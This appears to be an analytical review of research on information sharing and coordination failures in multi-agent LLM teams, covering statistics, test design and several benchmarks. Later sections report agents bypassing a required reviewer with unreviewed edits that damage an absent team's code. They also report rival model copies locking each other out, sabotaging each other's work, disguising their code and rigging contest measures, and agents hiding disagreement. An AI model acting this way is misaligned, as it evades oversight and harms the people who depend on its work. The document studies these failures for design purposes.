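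Even that depends on how Yadav and colleagues calculated their margins, which they don't explain. With five runs, the standard error should be multiplied by 2.78, but many researchers use 1.96, which suits large samples. If they used 1.96, a correct margin for either gain would be about 24 tasks. The protocol's gain would still just exceed that, but the bonus's gain wouldn't. They also compared three remedies, including hidden scores and history, across eight models. Of those 24 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance even if no remedy worked. The evidence that either remedy helped o3-mini is therefore fairly weak, and it doesn't show which one is better.

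Claude Sonnet 4's average with the protocol and its average with the bonus both fall inside its baseline interval, so neither change is significant. This doesn't prove the remedies have no effect. The range for the bonus runs from a loss of 33 tasks to a gain of 20, and either would matter to someone building a multi-agent system.

The o3 result is much more secure. Its gain from the bonus is about six times the margin, and the bonus beat the protocol by 37.2 ± 17.5 tasks.

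DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini also clearly gained, but the size of each gain depends on which of the model's two published baselines is right. Only the lower baselines, from the appendix, can be averages of five whole numbers. Measured from those baselines, the protocol's gain is 82 ± 32 tasks for DeepSeek-R1 and 82 ± 34 for GPT-5-mini.

### Longer runs and larger teams

Yadav and colleagues also ran teams for 10 and 30 rounds, and teams of 20 agents for 20 rounds, all without the protocol or the bonus. The table shows how many tasks each team completed, as a percentage of the number the scripted team completed under the same conditions.

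| Model | 10 agents, 10 rounds | 10 agents, 20 rounds | 10 agents, 30 rounds | 20 agents, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 78.9% | 83.3% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0% | 64.7% | 60.6% | 50.9% |
| o3-mini | 54.8% | 50.4% | 49.2% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6% | 45.8% | 68.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 38.6% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0% | 30.5% | 24.7% | 27.1% |
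| o3 | 15.2% | 16.9% | 25.5% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.0% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Scripted team (tasks) | 100 | 204 | 314 | 400.2 |

The o3 teams did relatively better in 30 rounds than in 20, and their messages per task fell from 29 to 19. Yadav and colleagues suggest that extra rounds let agents overcome early miscoordination. If so, a fix that mainly speeds up early coordination would help less in longer runs.

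DeepSeek-R1's lower score at 20 rounds raises a more serious doubt about its gain from the protocol. If the first half of a 20-round run goes like a 10-round run, teams completed about 76 tasks in the first half and only about 18 in the second. More likely, some of the 20-round teams broke down. The 20-round teams are the baseline for the protocol, which raised the score to 81.6%, only slightly above the 75.6% that teams without the protocol reached in 10 rounds. The protocol may mainly prevent occasional breakdowns, so a builder should look at each run as well as the average.

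The published account of the larger teams is misleading. According to Yadav and colleagues, pipeline efficiency fell from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini and from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the number of agents doubled. They conclude that agents in larger teams struggle to answer requests and submit finished work in time. But the two columns measure different things. For ten agents, efficiency is the share of submittable tasks that agents submitted. For 20 agents, it is the number of finished tasks divided by the 400 that the formula for the scripted team predicts:

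187 / 400 = 46.8% for o3-mini.

The same division reproduces the figures for all eight models.

As a share of the perfect-play score in both cases, o3-mini's score went from 50.4% to 46.7%, a change within the margin of error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 78.9% to 73.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell more, by about 14 points, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by about half. The share for o3 rose slightly, although Yadav and colleagues write that its efficiency more than halved.

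The response rates for 20 agents are not usable either. Each is 85% of the rate for ten agents, even for the scripted team, which answers everything. Nine separate measurements would be very unlikely to all fall by the same proportion.

Larger teams do lose output, but most lose much less than the efficiency figures suggest. It is unknown whether the remedies would prevent the loss. Under the protocol, agents must ask everyone who has a piece, so larger teams send more messages. The scripted team, which follows the same rule, exchanged about 1,570 messages when it had ten agents and 4,600 when it had 20. In a team of language models, each agent has to read its share of the messages.

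### A test with four conditions

A builder can answer most of these questions with a test that compares an ordinary team, a team with the protocol, a team with the bonus, and a team with both. Yadav and colleagues report no combined condition. For o3, the missing result would complete this table of finished tasks:

| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 34.4 | 100.0 |
| Protocol | 62.8 | Not tested |

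If the two gains added up, a team with both the protocol and the bonus would finish 34.4 + 28.4 + 65.6 = 128.4 tasks. A result near 100 would mean the protocol adds nothing once agents receive the bonus. If the result were well above 128, each remedy would be making the other more effective, perhaps because agents ask better questions and get answers.

The same sum for GPT-5-mini comes to 215 tasks, more than the scripted team completed. Its gains can't fully add together in this environment, so a weak combined result would be poor evidence of whether the remedies work well together. A model like this needs a harder test with more room for improvement.

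The scripted team should play at every team size and run length tested, with the same turn order and message delays as the models. If its score also falls, the task itself has become harder. If no script can do the task, a builder can create cases with known answers. Chu and Shen, for example, generated their cases from fixed probabilities so they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly.

The ordinary prompt should contain neutral text of the same length as the added rules. Bertalanič and Fortuna show why such a control matters. Their agents answered questions, read other agents' answers, and revised their own. In control runs, the agents reread their own answer or read answers to unrelated questions. Rereading alone improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and the results of real debate differed from those of rereading by no more than 3 points. Without the controls, the improvement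 would have looked like a benefit of debate.

A builder who finds that the protocol works should then remove one sentence at a time, because a sentence that looks like routine advice can account for nearly all of the effect. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents half of a calculation each and a storage space that they didn't know they shared. With GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read the other's entry in all 50 runs. After the researchers removed the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", this happened in only one run out of 50.

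### Measuring each step separately

The number of finished tasks shows whether a remedy helped, but not where. Separate measures for four steps can show this.

| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Asking | The share of missing facts that an agent requests from a current holder on its first turn with the task |
| Answering | The share of requests that each agent answers truthfully by its next turn |
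| Using | The share of delivered facts that appear correctly in the recipient's work |
| Finishing | The number of turns that a ready task waits before the agent submits it |

More sharing doesn't always produce better work, so a builder who measures only sharing can mistake a worse result for a success. When Park and colleagues trained agents on financial questions, the percentage of key facts that appeared in the messages rose from 23.1% to 48.6% on one test, but the score fell from 49.60 to 44.82.

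Counting what agents read can also mislead. In one run by Abrahamsson and colleagues, an agent read a teammate's answer of 77, noted that it was wrong for its own problem, and submitted the correct answer of 52. The software recorded that information had passed between the agents, but the information did not change the answer the agent submitted. To test whether shared information mattered, the researchers gave each agent a private storage space with the same commands. The number of runs in which both agents found the joint answer fell to zero, from 49 out of 50 in one version of the experiment and 47 out of 50 in the other.

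### Teams of different models

Tests on teams built from a single model, like those of Yadav and colleagues, can miss problems that appear in mixed teams. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to show the partner the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Since the players haven't agreed what the light means, showing the animal is the safe choice because it guarantees a net 5 points.

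Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 interpreted the same signal as "dog", a mismatch that a test with identical partners would have missed.

Newer models handle some coordination problems much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that play cooperative games, then let the models improve the programs by having them play with copies of themselves. In one kitchen of a cooking game, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 213 with a copy and 211 with a partner program from a separate run. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together. But in another kitchen, Astra's score fell from 214 to 177 with a separately written partner, so the result depends on the task.

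These experiments test whether partners understand each other, but a mixed team also needs all its members to be willing to share. One silent agent in ten would block about 35% of its teammates' early tasks. A builder should therefore test both an evenly mixed team and a team with a single agent of another model, and compute every measure separately for each model.

### How many runs are enough

If single runs vary with a standard deviation of s, a builder who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d needs roughly

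n = 15.7 × (s/d)²

runs per condition. This reproduces the numbers that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend. If the published margins use the multiplier for five runs, o3-mini's ordinary runs have a standard deviation of about 14 tasks. Detecting a gain of 20 tasks then takes about 8 runs per condition, and a gain of 10 takes 31. The formula is slightly optimistic for small numbers of runs, so it is sensible to add one or two.

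Testing whether two remedies strengthen or weaken each other takes twice as many runs per condition as detecting a difference of the same size between two conditions, because the calculation combines four uncertain averages instead of two. With o3's standard deviation of about 11 tasks under the protocol, detecting an interaction of 20 tasks takes about ten runs in each of the four conditions.

Testing every combination of remedy, team size and model mix takes many runs. *COOP²* (2026) crosses environments, models, communication structures and team sizes, which gives 36 settings and, at five runs each, 180 runs. A smaller plan is to run the four conditions at one team size, then compare only the best one with the ordinary prompt in a larger team and in a mixed team, which takes 80 runs at ten per condition. The larger team should be as big as the one the builder intends to use, because DeepSeek-R1's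 results with ten agents did not predict its collapse with 20.

Variation between runs comes from both the tasks and the agents, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends separating the two. In the sharing experiment, the scripted team's margin was only 2.3 tasks, so the random choice of tasks explains little of the variation among language models. Software releases differ much more in difficulty, so the team writing release notes should try all four conditions on each of several past releases and compare the results within each release. It should also alternate between conditions, in case the provider updates the model partway through.

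Repeating an experiment many times can't reveal a fault in the test software, because every run shares it. Abrahamsson and colleagues had a second researcher rebuild their experiment from a written description, without seeing the original code or results. The main pattern held, but one model coordinated 28 percentage points less often in the rebuilt version. They traced some differences in behaviour to technical details such as how strictly the software checked the format of replies. Before relying on a gain, a builder should at least count the rejected replies in each condition, since a protocol may appear to improve sharing when it only helps agents write valid commands.

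## When agents share and the group still fails

Protocols and sharing bonuses both help move information from an agent that has it to one that needs it. In the sharing experiment, agents mostly had to do just that, since each task listed the four pieces of information it required, a public directory showed who held them, and the system rejected incomplete work. In other settings, a team can talk a lot and still fail because nobody mentions the decisive fact, the recipient ignores it, or the help itself does damage.

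### Facts that nobody thinks to mention

Psychologists study such groups with the hidden-profile task. Each member gets a set of common facts and at least one private fact. The common facts favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when the members pool their private facts. The members don't know in advance that their information differs.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose a place of refuge. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. Each agent also has one private fact:

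- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel, leaving only North Hill. No single fact rules out either route, so each agent has little reason to think its own fact matters.

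Groups built from 15 models chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. People also struggled on three of these tasks, with an accuracy of 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% when everyone had all the facts.

Anthropic found the same problem in newer models. Its groups of four agents chose between two options, so guessing at random would have been right half the time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

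To find out why the groups failed, Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in its first message. Accuracy on 18 tasks rose to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but had failed earlier because they mostly discussed what everyone already knew.

"Optimal Policy" would probably do little for such a group. An agent can't ask for a fact it doesn't know exists, so the other agents would have no requests to answer. A plain instruction to share all information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23.3% to 46.7%, about halfway to the 73.3% it reached when it had all the facts.

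A more specific protocol worked better. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

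These gains may be smaller on the whole benchmark. Without the protocol, Flash scored 55.0% and Flash-Lite 39.4% on all 65 tasks, far above their starting points on the 18 tasks. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, although they chose 15 of the 18 tasks at random. Measured from the full-benchmark scores, the gains would be about 18 percentage points for Flash and 35 for Flash-Lite, instead of 55 and 70.

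The experiment also doesn't show whether sharing facts or objecting to the leading option helped more. Objections can lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to dissent, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

They didn't test a bonus for sharing facts. A bonus for every stated fact should work on these tasks, because each agent has only a handful of facts and full disclosure nearly solves the problem. With long documents, the same bonus would make the decisive fact hard to find among those the group already knows. Software would then have to identify the facts that are new to the group and reward only those, since the agents can't tell which ones they are.

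### Agents that hide their disagreement

An agent may also reach the right answer and then publicly agree with a wrong majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, modelled this with three quantities:

- c is the probability that an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer.
- a is the probability that such an agent then adopts that answer privately as well.
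- γ is the net rate at which visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer.

Suppose that nearly everyone is wrong. In each round, the small group of agents with the right answer grows or shrinks by a factor of

1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ.

The group grows if voiced disagreement wins over more agents than conformity loses, or (1 − c)·γ > c·a. Discussion can therefore rescue the team only if

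c < c* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold c* is about 0.55, so the team can recover even if agents hide half of their disagreements. If a is 0.9, meaning agents nearly always come to believe what they say, the threshold falls to 0.40.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on a hiring task with two candidates, in which the right choice is the candidate with more positive findings. All five panellists read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical panellist also had private notes with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it saw the weaker candidate ahead by 4 to 3. The panel then held three rounds of discussion, and each member could share one note per round.

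One round of sharing could be enough for the group to choose correctly. If five typical panellists each share a finding about the stronger candidate, everyone sees a lead of 7 to 4 for the right choice. But if they each share the finding that supports their current answer, everyone sees a lead of 8 to 3 for the wrong one. Models that reason before answering tended to share in the second way.

The researchers compared three prompts. One told agents to be honest even if they contradicted everyone else, one didn't mention the subject, and one told them that the team valued agreement. The agreement prompt increased hidden disagreement and reduced the accuracy gained from discussion. The honesty prompt did the opposite, so even a two-sentence protocol can help.

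The honesty instruction wasn't enough for reasoning models. They hid their disagreement less often than the others, but they adopted the majority's answer so readily that they stayed above their threshold with all three prompts. They gained more from discussion with reasoning turned off. Mansuri and colleagues also tested forcing agents to state their private answers. This helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the others were already stating theirs.

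The threshold is less sharp in practice than in the equation. The benefit of discussion declined gradually as teams moved above it, and teams recovered from a wrong majority more often than the equation predicted. They recovered when private clues reached the group, which the equation leaves out. The relationship held on HiddenBench and a set of medical cases, but was unclear on a set of questions that require several facts.

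No condition rewarded agents for dissent. The prompt that favoured agreement came close to rewarding conformity, since it told agents that they were "evaluated on team cohesion as well as on correctness", and it made teams worse. A bonus for disagreeing might reverse the effect, but it would also reward agents for objecting when the majority was right. A bonus for each new piece of evidence seems safer, though this is an inference from the hiring task, where the outcome depends on the shared notes.

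### Wrong answers from the right data

Even a team that exchanges the right information may not use it properly. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number and sorting a list, among the agents in teams of 2 to 100. The best of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 61.2% of the problems in teams of two and 18.1% in teams of 100.

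On the simplest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% for partly correct answers but only 62.0% for complete success. The researchers attribute this gap to poor reasoning, concluding that agents collect enough information but fail to combine it. The gap alone isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the partial score for these problems counts agents whose answers are close to the truth, and an agent that has heard from 95 of its 100 teammates may also be close.

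Liu, Yang and colleagues examined the logs of about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful, and found three overlapping kinds of failure.

| Failure | Runs | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent submitted before hearing from enough teammates | 112 | 76% |
| Agents submitted different answers | 90 | 61% |
| An agent received all the data but calculated wrongly | 86 | 58% |

The published percentages are about half as large because they also count successful runs in the total. In one run, an agent submitted after contacting 28 of 100 teammates. In another, the agents had all the data but submitted 619 instead of 620. So the benchmark contains many cases of unused or misused information, but missing information was more common.

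Under the third rule of "Optimal Policy", agents submit as soon as they have what a task requires. That works only if they can tell when they have it, and the system didn't reject incomplete answers. Software could instead count the contributions and block submission until all have arrived, and agents could run code for the arithmetic. Liu, Yang and colleagues propose checks for sufficient information and procedures for reaching agreement, but they didn't test either.

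A sharing bonus can't correct a calculation error, because the senders have already shared their information. There is better evidence for explicit rules. In the simulated clinic of Paliskara and colleagues, many agents had all the facts about a patient and did nothing. Instructions to act on new information raised success by about 25 percentage points.

### Coding partners that ignore each other's plans

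The paired coding agents in *CooperBench* often had information about their partner's work but did not adjust to it. Each agent added one feature to its own copy of a software project. The researchers merged the two sets of changes and tested the result. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the 652 tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that built both features.

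The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, but pairs that could send messages succeeded no more often than pairs that couldn't. Messages did reduce conflicting edits. Runs ended in conflicting edits 29.4% of the time when the first message contained a plan, and 51.5% of the time when it didn't. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly but never discussed the parameter values each agent's code should use.

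The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly stated what it was doing and the other acted as though it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise or gave its partner no way to check it. Poor communication, such as leaving a question unanswered, accounted for the remaining 26%. Rules about asking and answering mainly address this last group.

That may be why optimised prompts brought only marginal gains. The researchers suggest making promises checkable. An agent would paste the exact code its partner depends on into a message, and both would run a joint test before declaring the work finished. The researchers didn't test these measures. A bonus for each message would probably not help, because in the most common kind of failure the partner had already received the plan.

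Anthropic's game-building experiment gives some idea of how newer models handle shared code. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left many of their proposed changes unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely because they kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and merged most of the results. Someone who counts only conflicts could mistake agents that avoid each other for agents that cooperate.

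### Willingness to communicate among current models

The models in the sharing experiment date from 2025, and their successors also differ greatly in how readily they communicate. Eichhorn and colleagues gave five agents a message board but did not instruct them to use it. Each agent had eight test queries for each of the same eight functions, so by pooling their results, the agents could have had up to 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

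| Model | Score without the board | Messages per run | Change with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.314 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | +0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.021 |
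| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.010 |

Argon gained almost three times as much as Sol from about the same number of messages. Timing may explain the difference. In one run, Argon agents asked each other to hold their queries until they had a joint plan. In the corresponding Astra run, the agents shared their first results after using seven of their eight queries, too late to divide up the work. These two runs illustrate the explanation but don't prove it.

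Fable's agents shared posts on the board but rarely read it, so the posts could help few of them. With eight queries per function, only 4% of the agents read a teammate's message, and with 16 or 32 queries none did. About 92% of what they wrote was assertions, and they never asked for information.

Across the 13 models in the study, a model's score without the board correlated with the number of messages it sent, at about 0.76 based on the published averages. In the sharing experiment, the correlation between chat ratings and finished tasks was 0.16. The two figures measure different things, but the newer one, 0.76, is a reason not to assume that capable models generally share less.

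The ranking of companies hasn't carried over either. Claude Sonnet 4 came second in the sharing experiment and OpenAI's o3 came second to last, but among the newer models, Sonnet 5.5 posted nothing while OpenAI's Sol and Astra posted a great deal. A model that posts nothing isn't necessarily unwilling to cooperate, though. The 2025 models were told to help the group, whereas Eichhorn and colleagues scored each agent on its own predictions and didn't tell it that others had the same functions.

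Some of the silent models do help when they can see that a teammate needs something. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested pairs in which one agent was stuck until the other changed a file. GPT-6 Luna agents made the change in about 70% of cases and Sonnet 5.5 agents in 29%. On tasks adapted from CooperBench, the figures were 56% for Luna and 89% for Sonnet. The two studies also used different reasoning settings, so the tasks may not explain the whole contrast.

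The findings on 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to which current models will share, or how much a remedy will help. A model like Argon already pools its data and may gain little from a protocol. Luna and Sonnet 5.5 might respond to a rule that makes agents ask for what they need, because the request would show that someone needs help. A bonus for each post would reward Fable's agents for summaries that nobody opens, so the bonus should depend on whether a teammate uses the information. All of this is inference, since Eichhorn and colleagues tested neither instructions to share nor bonuses.

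### Favours that bypass the reviewer

Helpfulness can also cause harm. In experiments by Choudhury and colleagues, each agent could edit only its own files and had to send a reviewer any request to change other files. The reviewer soon became unavailable. If agent A needed a change in agent B's file, B could still make it, but nobody would check whether it broke something for a third team. The two agents had separate tasks and no shared reward.

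Choudhury and colleagues call such an unreviewed change a favour. At least one favour occurred in 58.8% of runs on their benchmark, FavorBench, and in 95% of runs on the tasks adapted from CooperBench. Many helpers acted without being asked directly. DeepSeek agents volunteered more than 80% of their favours on FavorBench, often after seeing a teammate's request to the reviewer.

In some FavorBench tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's software, but a safe alternative existed. On these tasks, 43.7% of favours did damage. Sonnet 5.5's rate was at most 1.4%, because it usually found the safe alternative. The other three models' rates ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the model and its earlier tasks.

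The helpers damaged the absent team's interests, but how far they broke a rule is debatable. The instructions told agents to send requests for other agents' files to the reviewer, but the system let every agent edit its own files at any time. An owner could reasonably conclude that it was free to decide on changes to its own file.

Choudhury and colleagues tested several rules on GPT-6 Luna. When they told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, direct requests stopped, but helpers could still see the requests in the shared channel. Favours fell only from 86% to 61% of tasks and were just as likely to do harm. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours, but then none of the blocked agents finished their tasks.

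The researchers also tried to make the favours safer. One prompt included a warning that agents would be penalised for harming the absent team. Other agents received automatic test results showing damage from earlier changes. Every task in this comparison had a harmful option. The last two columns, calculated by multiplying the published rates, show how often agents gave harmful help and safe help.

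| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks with a safe favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 43% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 54% |
| Test results listing recent edits | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 61% |
| Test results naming the edit at fault | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 69% |

The penalty and the most specific feedback reduced harmful favours by about the same amount, but agents given the feedback gave far more safe help. The penalty also shows that a payoff written into a prompt can make agents more careful, just as the sharing bonus made some of them more generous. Both measures need tests that detect harm to people outside the team.

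A badly worded protocol could make this problem worse. Luna's agents stopped doing favours when they had only four turns per task, but an instruction to help whenever possible raised the rate of favours to 87%. A rule to help teammates should therefore distinguish between sending information and changing something. On the release team, an agent could send a test result immediately but would need a review before editing a setting for the payments agent. A bonus for each act of help would have a similar weakness, because it would reward a harmful edit as much as a safe one. Choudhury and colleagues didn't test such a bonus.

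### Conflicting goals and misplaced trust

Some teams fail because their members have conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model it tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

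Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce had usually recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions. They removed their hostile code, explained the problem, and asked for a human to step in.

Sharing information helped these agents understand the conflict, but it couldn't make three languages compatible, and neither would a sharing bonus. A protocol could tell agents to stop when a teammate undoes their work, compare instructions, and ask a person to decide. This follows what agents did in the successful runs, but Anthropic didn't test it as a rule. Letting the agents settle the conflict themselves is riskier. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest, and one of them looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured its own language.

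In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether agents can recognise a bad source. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what honest scouts said. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

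Instructing agents to rely on their teammates would make them easier to deceive. But if they were told to distrust any report that nobody else confirms, they would distrust the decisive fact in a hidden-profile task, because it comes from only one agent. Anthropic warns that adjusting an agent's general level of trust fixes one of these failures but worsens the other.

A protocol would have to distinguish an unconfirmed report from a contradicted one. One of Anthropic's scripted baselines ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it, and a builder could give agents the same rule. Anthropic used this baseline only for comparison, so we don't know how well language models would follow the rule. The rule also requires at least three sources on the same question. A bonus for true reports could discourage lying by agents that respond to rewards, but only if software can check the reports,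 as it could in the sharing experiment. The bonus would not deter an outside agent that has its own reasons to lie.
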